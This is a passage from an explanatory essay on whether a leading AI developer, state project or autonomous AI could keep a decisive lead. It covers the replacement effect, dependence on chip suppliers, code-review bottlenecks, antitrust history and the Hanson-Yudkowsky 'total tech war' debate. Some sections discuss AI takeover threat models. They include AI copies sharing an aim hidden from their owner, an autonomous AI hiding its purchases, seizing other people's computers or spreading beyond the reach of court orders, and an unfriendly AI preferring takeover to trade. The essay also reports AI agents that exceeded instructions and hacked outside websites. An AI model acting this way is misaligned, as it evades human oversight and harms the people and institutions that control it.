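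Bostrom had made much the same argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which a commenter quoted under Dai's post. He wrote that bureaucracy and agency problems would presumably limit an AI project "so long as it is operated by humans". The parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a project that the AI ran itself could avoid many of these problems. It would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe, which would help protect its lead in ideas.

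In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned how much of the problem loyalty would solve. In his experience of large companies, the plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, but he didn't disagree with it. Copies would have this difficulty too, since a copy that has spent a week on one part of a project knows things that the others don't, and telling all of them takes time. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers will put copies in contact so that they can share what they learn.

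Dai answered with a design from Hanson, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only when coordination would add value. Shah worried that a division with no outside competitors might become inefficient and have nothing to replace it, though he wasn't sure. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had told him that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and hadn't explained what else was needed.

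The shared goals are an assumption. Two copies start with identical parameters, but their behaviour also depends on their instructions and on what they have read since. If one copy's task is to cut costs and another's is to find safety problems, they may well argue as two departments would. If they keep learning after they separate, their parameters will differ too. Dai thinks copies of an AGI could specialise and "probably" keep the same values. He is less hopeful about software emulations of human brains, because choosing the best emulation for each job would produce a workforce with different values. Shah adds that if a company used many specialised AI services instead of one general system, principal-agent problems would probably arise between the services.

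Copies may also be so alike that one checking another's work overlooks the same error, which could worsen Coase's second cost, bad decisions about resources. They may also share an aim that they hide from their owner. For a selling developer or a state-run project, that would be a far worse agency problem than a few disloyal employees, but for an autonomous AI leader a workforce with a shared hidden aim would be an advantage.

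Even if Dai is right about efficiency, we can't tell from his argument which organisation will gain. Rivals with equally good AI systems could reorganise in the same way, and all of them would grow. The leader would pull ahead only if it alone had a system good enough to replace people, or if it alone was willing to centralise. Shah thought existing laws would stop companies from going that far, and worried more about governments whose citizens could no longer control them. Dai expected competition between countries to favour centralisation anyway, but he admitted that many intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, also on the basis of theory.

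### Reluctance to replace a profitable product

A well-run dominant firm may still choose not to innovate. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the reason, known as the replacement effect, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist that invents something better loses the profit on its old product, while a newcomer has no such profit to lose.

Suppose an established firm and a newcomer could each spend $55 million to develop a better version of the established firm's product. The table shows what each would earn over the product's life, in millions of dollars, before subtracting that cost.

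| | Established firm | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither develops it | 100 | 0 |
| Only the established firm develops it | 150 | 0 |
| Only the newcomer develops it | 40 | 60 |

If the established firm feels safe, it compares 150 with 100 and does nothing, because a gain of 50 doesn't cover the cost. The newcomer goes ahead because it would gain 60. If the invention made the old product worthless, which *Product Innovation Incentives* calls the drastic case, the newcomer would earn the full 150, and the difference between the two firms' gains would be larger.

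Twenty years after Arrow, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that an established firm has more to lose when it faces entry. If a newcomer is about to develop the product, the established firm earns 150 by developing it first and 40 if the newcomer does. Being first is therefore worth 110 to the established firm but only 60 to the newcomer, so the established firm should be willing to spend more. The same holds whenever one seller would earn more than two competing sellers combined, which is normally true because competition lowers prices.

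The same table gives both results, depending on whether the established firm expects a challenger. If $55 million guaranteed that the firm would get the product first, the money would be worth spending once the firm thought the newcomer had more than a one-in-twelve chance of success.

Research is rarely that certain, however. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* examines Gilbert and Newbery's claim that their result holds even when inventions are uncertain. If both firms might fail, the established firm keeps earning its 100 while neither succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer that earns nothing. The outcome also depends on whether past research gives a firm an advantage. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to shut out a rival in some models where spending reliably produces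 the invention. In other models, a firm's earlier work has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so nobody can get ahead. AI research is somewhere in between, since a developer's experience accumulates but many of its experiments fail.

The newcomer could also sell its invention. In the example, the invention is worth 60 to the newcomer and 110 to the established firm, so any price between those figures leaves both better off. *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000) finds that a successful newcomer would license its invention to the established firm instead of entering the market. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) argues that if firms can trade patents, whichever is better at research wins the race, and the established firm is no more likely to buy the newcomer's patent than the newcomer is to buy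 the established firm's. Companies can make such deals if the law allows them, but two governments competing for military advantage probably wouldn't.

Unlike office politics, the replacement effect would persist if copies of an AI replaced the human staff, because an AI instructed to maximise the company's profit would make the same calculation. At present the effect is probably weak among companies that sell AI, because each has close rivals and expects them to release something better within months. This is the situation Gilbert and Newbery described. A company that got far ahead might feel safe enough to slow down, which would give its followers time to catch up. But it might delay only the release and keep using the better model for its own research.

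A state-run project has no product profits to protect, though an agency may still defend an existing programme against a better one. An autonomous AI leader might face the replacement effect more literally. If it couldn't be sure a more capable successor would share its goals, improving itself could prevent it from achieving any of them. That might make it cautious about recursive self-improvement, unless it feared a rival was about to overtake it.

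### Dependence on suppliers

During the 2008 debate, Hanson posted extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, perhaps because our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. His example, recorded in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, was space colonies that would produce almost all their own materials and energy. Hardly anyone wants a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, though it would be easier to build.

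Hanson saw the same mistake in the idea that a small group with a breakthrough in AI could suddenly grow big enough to take over the world. That could happen only if progress in the group's field depended solely on advances within the field, and the group could keep producing them by itself. But innovation in each part of the world depends on innovation in the others. He granted that small isolated units were becoming more capable, but so were units that traded, and those remained far ahead.

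Yudkowsky replied that automation could change this. Automating one step doesn't help much while people still do the others, because the process can't run at full speed until no step depends on a person. But an operation that must be repeated trillions of times has to be automated, since nobody could build a chip if each transistor needed a person to watch it. He expected people to disappear from production gradually, as they were doing in DNA sequencing.

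Hanson agreed about the gradual trend but said that automation was a separate matter from local production. He was right that a process without people still needs inputs, and a factory without workers can buy its parts from other factories without workers. Yudkowsky then pointed out that computers do most of their own calculations, even though sending data to distant specialised machines costs almost nothing. That example is weaker now, because anyone who uses a chatbot sends the work to specialised chips in a distant data centre.

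A leading AI developer needs advanced chips, electricity and data centres. Only a few firms make the chips, using machines from ASML, and many developers rent their computing power from a cloud company. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve the leader. A power company or data centre owner could stop the leader's systems the same day, but a chipmaker could only stop the leader from adding more computing power, because the chips it had already delivered would keep working. If the leader had twice as much computing power as the follower and couldn't buy any more, while the follower's grew by 50% a year, the follower would need about 20 months to catch up. That is much longer than the recent leads of AI companies, which have been a few months.

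A supplier that refuses to sell to the leader gives up a large sale, and the leader may be able to outbid everyone else. If several suppliers could do the job, refusal would limit the leader only if all of them refused. A chipmaker does, however, have a commercial reason to keep the followers in business, since it can charge more when several customers compete for its chips than when one customer dominates. It can also raise its price as the leader grows richer, taking part of the income that the leader would otherwise reinvest in hardware.

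A developer that sells AI can do little to avoid this dependence. A state-run project can order domestic firms to supply it, but it can't order ASML to do so, because ASML is under another government's jurisdiction. An autonomous AI leader might hide who was really buying, or take over other people's computers, as Yudkowsky imagined.

Trade among firms at peace is also a poor guide to how much a leader would depend on others in a conflict. In the same debate, Hanson wrote that it would be far better if firms that developed brain emulations let themselves become interdependent because they expected other firms to do the same. A leader that expected a conflict would instead stockpile chips and build its own power plants first. Doing so would probably raise its costs and slow its growth, giving rivals a chance to catch up, but a supplier's refusal to sell would then hurt it much less.

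### People as the bottleneck

Yudkowsky's remark about the last person in the process applies to software companies today. Even at Anthropic, where AI now leads a good part of the research, people set the direction and check much of the work. Two studies from 2026 measure what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. The company's chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone normally reviews before it goes into the product. The company reached the target after ten months, with the average active developer going from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

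The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered about 84%, up from about 19%.

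The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures would miss problems that take longer to appear. They also consider the company close to a best case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

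So the bottleneck was partly a choice. The company got past it by having people check less, and others have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one firm, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Review is a form of supervision, worth paying for when the owner doesn't know whether the worker is competent and shares the owner's aims. Dai's company of loyal copies could skip it. If a company only hopes its copies are loyal, skipping review saves the same money but adds a risk that the number of merged pull requests doesn't measure.

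The slow pace of the change may also make a short lead less valuable. In the same company, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests three and six months after adopting AI, and twice as many after nine months. The study can't separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models over the same period. But if practice explains much of the gain, a leader that gets a better model six months before its rivals may lose its advantage before its staff learn to use the model fully.

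*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by 30%.

The gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases is a little misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents that work alone can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, still far more than 30%. A release can also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases doesn't show.

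Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that each unit of one needs a fixed amount of the other. For a single stage that gives equal weight to AI output A and human effort H, the formula for output Y is:

Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises Y by 26%, and so would infinite AI output, because human effort is then the only limit. The equal weights are only for illustration, but Y has a ceiling with any weights as long as the stage needs people.

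If a leader and its rivals all still rely on people to test and approve results, the leader might therefore get little more done than they do, even with much better AI. The first of them to remove people from a stage entirely no longer faces this limit, and a small lead in capability could then become a large lead in output. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over the later stages itself.

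They also found a bottleneck outside the developers' organisations. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four. This bottleneck limits a company that has to find customers, but it wouldn't limit a state-run project or an autonomous AI leader that wrote software for its own use. A company that sells software could also avoid it for the tools it uses in its own research.

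## Law and the state above the firm

A government can forbid a leading firm's contracts, make it share what it knows with rivals, break it up or take it over, whereas customers and suppliers can limit it only by refusing to deal with it. Some of the once-dominant firms cited in the overtaking argument may have lost their leads partly because of such government measures.

### What antitrust law forbids

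The main US law against monopoly is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, explains that courts apply it in two steps. They first ask whether the firm has monopoly power, meaning a lasting ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. Courts rarely find such power in a firm with less than half the sales in its market, or in one that new competitors could soon constrain. They then ask how the firm got or kept its position. Winning a monopoly with a better product is legal, but using exclusive contracts or predatory pricing to get or keep one may be illegal.

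A company would not break US antitrust law merely by having an AI that improved itself until no rival could compete. It might break the law later, for example by paying chipmakers not to supply anyone else. Courts also judge power mainly by sales, which lets them identify market dominance but not a capability lead, because a system that a developer keeps for its own research adds nothing to its market share.

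Even market dominance may be hard to prove. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024) told the Justice Department that AI is many markets, not one, and that some AI products compete with products that don't use AI. If a court counts those other products as part of the market, each AI developer's share is smaller.

EU law doesn't forbid dominance either, but it does forbid a dominant firm from abusing its position, which can include charging unfairly high prices. US courts normally leave high prices alone. In exceptional cases, EU law can also require a dominant firm to license something that rivals can't do without. The European Commission decides cases itself and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, subject to appeal, whereas the US Justice Department has to persuade a judge first.

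Under the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, a company with enough users and revenue becomes a "gatekeeper" for services such as search engines and operating systems. It must then follow a fixed list of rules, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that it excluded anyone. As passed, the act covers virtual assistants but has no category for general-purpose AI models.

### From complaint to remedy

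The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) gives the history of the Google search case. The Justice Department and 11 states filed their complaint on 20 October 2020. The two sides exchanged evidence for years before the trial, which ran from September to November 2023. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by paying browser makers, phone makers and carriers billions to make Google the default. He held a second hearing, on remedies, in the spring of 2025 and announced his decision on 2 September.

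The mildest tool is an order to stop the illegal conduct. Mehta barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, its Chrome browser and its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and records of how users interact with its results, and for a time to sell them search results to show their own users. But he refused to make Google sell Chrome, because Google hadn't used Chrome for the illegal restraints. He also let Google keep paying to be the default, since some of the companies that receive the payments could hardly survive without them. The judgment lasts six years. The governments had asked for up to ten, and Google for three.

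More drastic remedies need stronger proof. A court can find a firm liable by inferring that the firm's conduct could have contributed significantly to keeping its monopoly, but it needs a clearer causal link to break the firm up. Mehta explained that courts don't demand full proof that the firm would otherwise have lost its position because nobody can reconstruct how, for example, search engines would have developed without ten years of default deals. Google's expert said he couldn't do so either.

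Merger control works earlier than the other tools because the government can sue to block a takeover before it happens. It can stop a leading AI developer from buying its closest rival, but not from outgrowing that rival.

Data sharing and compulsory licensing, which requires a firm to let others use its inventions, would shrink an AI leader's lead in ideas. But while a court can look up a firm's patents, it may not know which secret methods to ask for. A break-up might work unusually well because each half of an AI developer could keep a copy of the leading model, whereas the two halves of a telephone company can't both own the same line. The halves of the AI developer would still have to divide its chips and staff.

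### Four leads and what ended them

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the 20th century. The Justice Department sued it in 1949, and a 1956 settlement made AT&T license nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly without charge, and largely confined it to regulated communications. In 2020 the economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led other firms to build more inventions on AT&T's patents outside telecommunications, but had no measurable effect within it, where AT&T could still keep rivals from reaching customers.

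A second suit, filed in 1974, ended in AT&T's break-up on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance business, where its share of revenue fell from about 90% to a little over half by the mid-1990s. MCI, which carried calls by microwave, had been competing for long-distance customers since the 1970s, but it had to connect to local networks, most of which AT&T owned before the break-up. New technology had made competition possible, and the break-up removed AT&T's reason and ability to obstruct it.

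The law's role is less clear in the case against Microsoft, which the government filed in May 1998. Microsoft had shut Netscape's browser and the Java programming language out of the easiest routes to users because it saw both as threats to Windows. The trial judge ordered the company to split in two. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but set the break-up aside, because the judge hadn't held a hearing on it or properly explained it. Microsoft then settled, agreeing to stop certain conduct.

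By that time Netscape had lost most of its users. Windows remained the leading operating system for personal computers for many years, and Microsoft's hold on computing weakened mainly because people moved to the web and to phones. The Cato Institute credits competition for this. Others credit the law, arguing that court supervision left Microsoft less free to do to Google what it had done to Netscape. Such caution would be hard to detect in sales figures, so the data fit both explanations.

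Neither the law nor new competition had ended Google's lead in search when Mehta announced his remedies. No rival had taken market share from Google, and no new competitor had entered the market. But tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have used a search engine to find. The first witness at the 2025 hearing testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had said at the 2023 trial. Mehta therefore also applied his order to Gemini, to keep Google from extending its dominance to chatbots.

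The parties still disagree about why Google leads. Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland writes in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) that people use Google because they want to, and that the court ignored intense competition, including from start-ups. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*, eight economists, lawyers and technologists take the opposing view and call for a stronger remedy. The state governments object that Google can still buy default placement with what it gained illegally, according to Dreid's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) argues that the order is too broad because it covers AI markets that were never part of the trial.

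Mehta's findings support one part of the persistence argument. He found that the default deals kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve, so in search, user data helped entrench the leader. But Google's contracts strengthened this feedback loop between usage and quality, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI developers have one as strong.

The Meta case is the best evidence that new competition can limit a firm's dominance. The FTC sued in December 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of whether it had one earlier. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that TikTok and YouTube now competed with it. That competition arose without any help from the courts. But the ruling doesn't show what Instagram would have become as an independent rival,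 and the FTC could have tried to block that purchase in 2012.

Of these four companies, AT&T is the clearest example of a court helping to end a lead. In that case, newcomers already existed and one obstacle held them back. This is a reason to doubt that antitrust could create a competitor to an AI leader if none was close behind.

Critics of enforcement think it could also do harm. Manne and colleagues point out that OpenAI outcompeted technology giants with far more data, and argue that holding those giants back would remove some of the strongest competition in AI. Enforcers worried more about the giants. In May 2024 Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that data and computing power could give already dominant firms a substantial advantage. Goldstein and Salib would, for now, leave alone any market power AI companies acquire, because the prospect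 of monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate. That argument is less reassuring if the concern is that innovation will put one company beyond anyone's control.

### How fast courts move

The appeals court in the Microsoft case remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". AI could change even faster than that industry did. Several recent estimates suggest that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles roughly every four months. The last column of the table shows how many doublings would fit into the length of each case if the doubling time were exactly four months.

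| Case | Filed | Outcome | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, licensing | January 1949 | Settlement, January 1956 | 84 | 21 |
| AT&T, break-up | November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 109 | 27 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Court approves settlement, November 2002 | 54 | 13 |
| Google search | October 2020 | Remedies announced, September 2025 | 58 | 15 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Ruling for Meta, November 2025 | 59 | 15 |

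The Google case spans 14.6 doublings before rounding, which multiplies task length by about 25,000. If AI could do one-hour tasks when the government filed its complaint, it could do tasks that take a person about 12 years of full-time work when the judge announced the remedies. With a doubling time of seven months, task length would grow only about 325-fold, to about two months of full-time work. In either case, the judge would be writing rules for products that had changed greatly since the complaint.

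The calculation assumes the trend will last five years, and nobody knows whether it will. It also doesn't show that the leader would get further ahead during the case, because its rivals' systems would be improving too. Companies may also change their behaviour before a judge makes them. Google told Mehta that it had already removed the contract terms he had found exclusionary.

Since GPT-4, no company has held first place on Epoch AI's index for longer than about half a year, so the Google case would have outlasted nine such leads in a row. Each lead would have ended before a court could act, leaving nothing to remedy. Antitrust would matter for a lead that lasted, but a leader that could do something irreversible within five years would have done it before the remedy arrived.

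The Google case isn't over either. Google appealed in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the Justice Department and states cross-appealed in February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). The remedies took effect on 3 February, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that in May Google still hadn't had to hand over any data, because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and eligible companies were undecided.

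By late October, Mehta was complaining about the delays (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, the technical committee that helps carry out the judgment told him that Google could feasibly supply search results to AI companies (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear arguments in both the Google and Meta cases in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

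Governments can act much faster under laws other than antitrust. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes. An antitrust case takes years largely because the court has to define a market and work out the effects of the firm's conduct, whereas a government can order a firm to stop doing something specific before the arguments are heard.

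### Regulators and promises in 2026

American regulators are investigating the leading AI developers over dangers their technology may pose to consumers, not over their lead in AI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that these companies had disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the agency was expected to demand information within weeks. In *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, Keith (2026) contrasts the investigation with the FTC's 2024 competition inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The new investigation could restrict what a leading developer does with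 its AI without reducing its lead.

The day before, technology leaders had signed an accord at the White House. Ruberry (2026) calls it self-regulatory in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The FTC can still act against companies whose public promises deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. It is unclear whether a broken promise about AI safety would count as deception.

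The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't have to show that the developer is dominant. But these powers apply mainly to models on the EU market, and the act exempts purely military uses. A leader that could do without European customers might keep its best system for its own research and largely avoid the Commission's powers.

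### Could rivals agree to slow down?

Antitrust law also restricts what a leader and its followers can agree on. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who saw no need for a waiver because OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks.

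Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law allows AI companies to agree to slow down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created a problem for themselves by calling for a slowdown, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they could have proposed joint safety procedures instead, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful.

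Two precedents are discouraging for the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers collaborated on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about a billion dollars. This case is a less exact parallel because the carmakers agreed to hold back a safeguard rather than a danger.

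Sharing information about dangerous behaviour and agreeing on tests are therefore probably lawful, while an explicit agreement to limit how fast everyone trains new models would carry much more legal risk. Each company can still slow down on its own, and OpenAI had just delayed a model for safety reasons. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them.

Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, because a slowdown that is good for safety can also make the leader's position last longer. Suppose the leader is one doubling ahead, and every developer's systems double in ability every four months. If all developers agree to take eight months per doubling instead, the capability lead stays the same, but the follower needs eight months rather than four to reach the leader's present position.

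### What makes the law bind

Judges depend on other people to carry out their judgments, because they can't physically stop a company themselves. If Google defied Judge Mehta, he could impose fines, and its banks would hand over the money. Apple could ignore an exclusive contract with Google, knowing that no court would enforce it. As a last resort, officers could enter Google's buildings. These measures work because Google needs banks, partners and premises, and the people who provide them obey the courts.

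A developer that sells to customers is fully exposed to this pressure because its customers pay through banks, its employees could go to prison, and its data centres are at known addresses. Its best chance of escape would be to influence the government, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a corporation that takes control through lobbying. That would take time, and the company would be subject to the law until it succeeded.

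Domestic antitrust law doesn't apply to a state-run project. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that even the Postal Service, which sells to the public like a company, can't be sued under the antitrust laws because it is part of the federal government. Other laws may still restrict such a project. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later because Congress hadn't given him that power, and he returned the mills. So courts can decide a major case in less time than a typical AI lead lasts, at least if the facts are simple. But the ruling depended on Truman, who controlled the army, choosing to obey it.

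Governments can also take over a company legally. In 2008 the researcher Carl Shulman expected that a government would nationalise any firm that gained a decisive lead. Governments have taken control of companies in wartime. President Wilson, for example, took control of America's railways in December 1917, under a law Congress had passed the year before, and returned them in 1920. A government that saw a company gaining the power to overrule it would have an even stronger reason to do so.

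Shulman's expectation is reasonable if officials recognise the lead in time. That is harder than it was with railways, because the best system may be unreleased and the company knows more about it than anyone else. Officials may also hesitate to take over a company whose staff could resign or whose systems the armed forces already use. Nationalisation would stop the company from dominating, but the lead would pass to the government, and the antitrust laws that applied to the company would not apply to the government.

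An autonomous AI leader couldn't be a defendant under present law, since an AI system isn't a legal person. It has no property to confiscate and can't go to prison. When AI agents hacked outside websites in 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into the companies that had made them. Courts could reach an autonomous leader only through the people and machines it needed, such as by ordering a cloud company to shut it down or a bank to freeze an account held on its behalf. Such orders would work against a system that ran in a few large data centres. If it had spread to computers whose owners didn't know it was there, or to a country that ignored the orders, the court would have no one it could compel to act.

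## Competing for customers and competing for control

Courts seldom act against a dominant firm, but its customers limit it constantly, because it earns money only if they agree to buy. A leading AI developer that sells access faces the same limit. That limit might disappear if the developer, or the AI itself, could use the AI's capabilities to achieve its goals without relying on customers.

### What the need to sell does to a firm

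Suppose 100 customers value a product at $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100, and each extra copy costs nothing to make. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price can't do better than charging $50. At that price, 51 customers pay a total of $2,550 for copies they value at a total of $3,825, so they keep a third of the gain even though the firm has no rival. The other 49 go without, but the firm can't take anything from them.

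A firm that knew what each customer was willing to pay could keep nearly all the gain from each sale. An AI company that sees its customers' work might get closer to this than most firms do. Even so, nobody would pay more than the product was worth to them, which depends on their alternatives. A company that has dismissed its programmers because an AI writes its code will find it much harder to refuse a price rise than it would have before it subscribed.

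Customers can also leave quickly. OpenRouter lets developers switch between many companies' models. According to the investor Tunguz, weekly use of xAI's models there had fallen 90% from its late-2025 peak by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, so the drop is weak evidence about xAI's business as a whole, but it shows how easily an AI company can lose buyers who only need to change a setting.

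A firm also has no power over people who don't want its product. Even at its height, Kodak had no control over anyone who didn't take photographs.

### Doing without customers

At present a developer can usually earn more by selling its AI than by keeping it for its own use, because customers have factories, licences, patients and knowledge of their trades that the developer lacks. A more capable AI could replace some of that knowledge, but not the factories or the licences.

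A leader that keeps its AI in-house still has to sell to customers unless it can make everything it needs or take it from others without their consent. Even Hanson's UberTool would have had to sell what it made in the industries it entered, and buyers would have shared the gains through lower prices.

Yudkowsky said he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool company that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such tools wouldn't act that way. By that standard, an AI company preparing to list its shares still expects to need buyers, though perhaps only until it has raised enough money.

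### The argument over "total tech wars"

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late November 2008. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that began running simulated researchers on computer chips one day before anyone else. If the surrounding technology were advanced enough, the state might have its researchers running at a million times human speed within two hours. It could publish its methods so that others could join in, but then it would have to trust that none of them was hiding a way to run researchers even faster.

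Hanson replied on 29 November with a post called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that any new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. In a total war, each side believes that the other wants complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each side therefore refuses to share technology and tolerates little dissent at home. There may be no fighting for a long time, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn the accumulated resources into military power at the end.

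Hanson called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. He accepted that a group with a sudden breakthrough might wage total war, and that others with good reason to expect this might have to do the same. But he wrote in his and Yudkowsky's collected posts that most conflicts in our society take place "within systems of peace and property", where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He argued that anyone who thought AI would be different had to explain why, since the same story could be told about any important technology. He also said governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

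Foresight Institute's *SKIM THE MANUAL* describes the mechanism behind such prophecies as a Hobbesian trap, in which each side has a reason to strike first because it expects the other to. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each side, striking first is worth 6, and being struck first is worth 0. A side that thinks the other will attack with probability p expects 10·(1 − p) from staying peaceful, so it will strike if p exceeds 40%. Even though both sides prefer peace, they may go to war if they become suspicious enough.

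Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might provoke violence. He called the situation "winner take all" and said the technology could create it even if nobody made a mistake. To show this, he imagined an "unfriendly" AI, one whose goals leave out human welfare, that had just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. He measured its options in utilons, units of how much an agent values an outcome.

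| The AI's choice | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Share technology and trade | 10 |
| Take over the universe | 1,000 |

In the Hobbesian trap, each side will keep the peace if it trusts the other to do the same, so reassurance can prevent a war. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, the AI does better by taking over even if everyone else is peaceful, so reassuring it achieves nothing. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two situations AI will create.

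Yudkowsky thought that depended on the technological landscape, and he described three possibilities:

- **Smooth.** Nobody can pull far enough ahead to dominate, even if the participants share nothing.
- **Somewhat steep.** If participants keep their technology to themselves, one of them will come to dominate through compound growth. If they share it, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and can't dominate.
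- **Cliffs.** Even if everyone has shared everything up to now, the next discovery may give one participant the option of taking over. A participant could also leave the agreement, go on using what the others publish, and add its own secrets.

He said self-fulfilling prophecies were possible only in the somewhat steep landscape, where expecting others to hoard is a reason to hoard. He placed nanotechnology there and AI among the cliffs.

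The evidence from 2026 fits a smooth or somewhat steep landscape better than one with a cliff. The leading model changes every few months, and the best estimate so far is that AI's contribution to its own improvement isn't yet self-sustaining. But a cliff might not show up in such data until somebody reached it, so Yudkowsky's claim about AI remains open.

Hanson was not persuaded. He answered that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" is total war, whether the winner shoots the losers or lets them starve. He agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade, but he was still waiting for an argument that AI would contain such cliffs.

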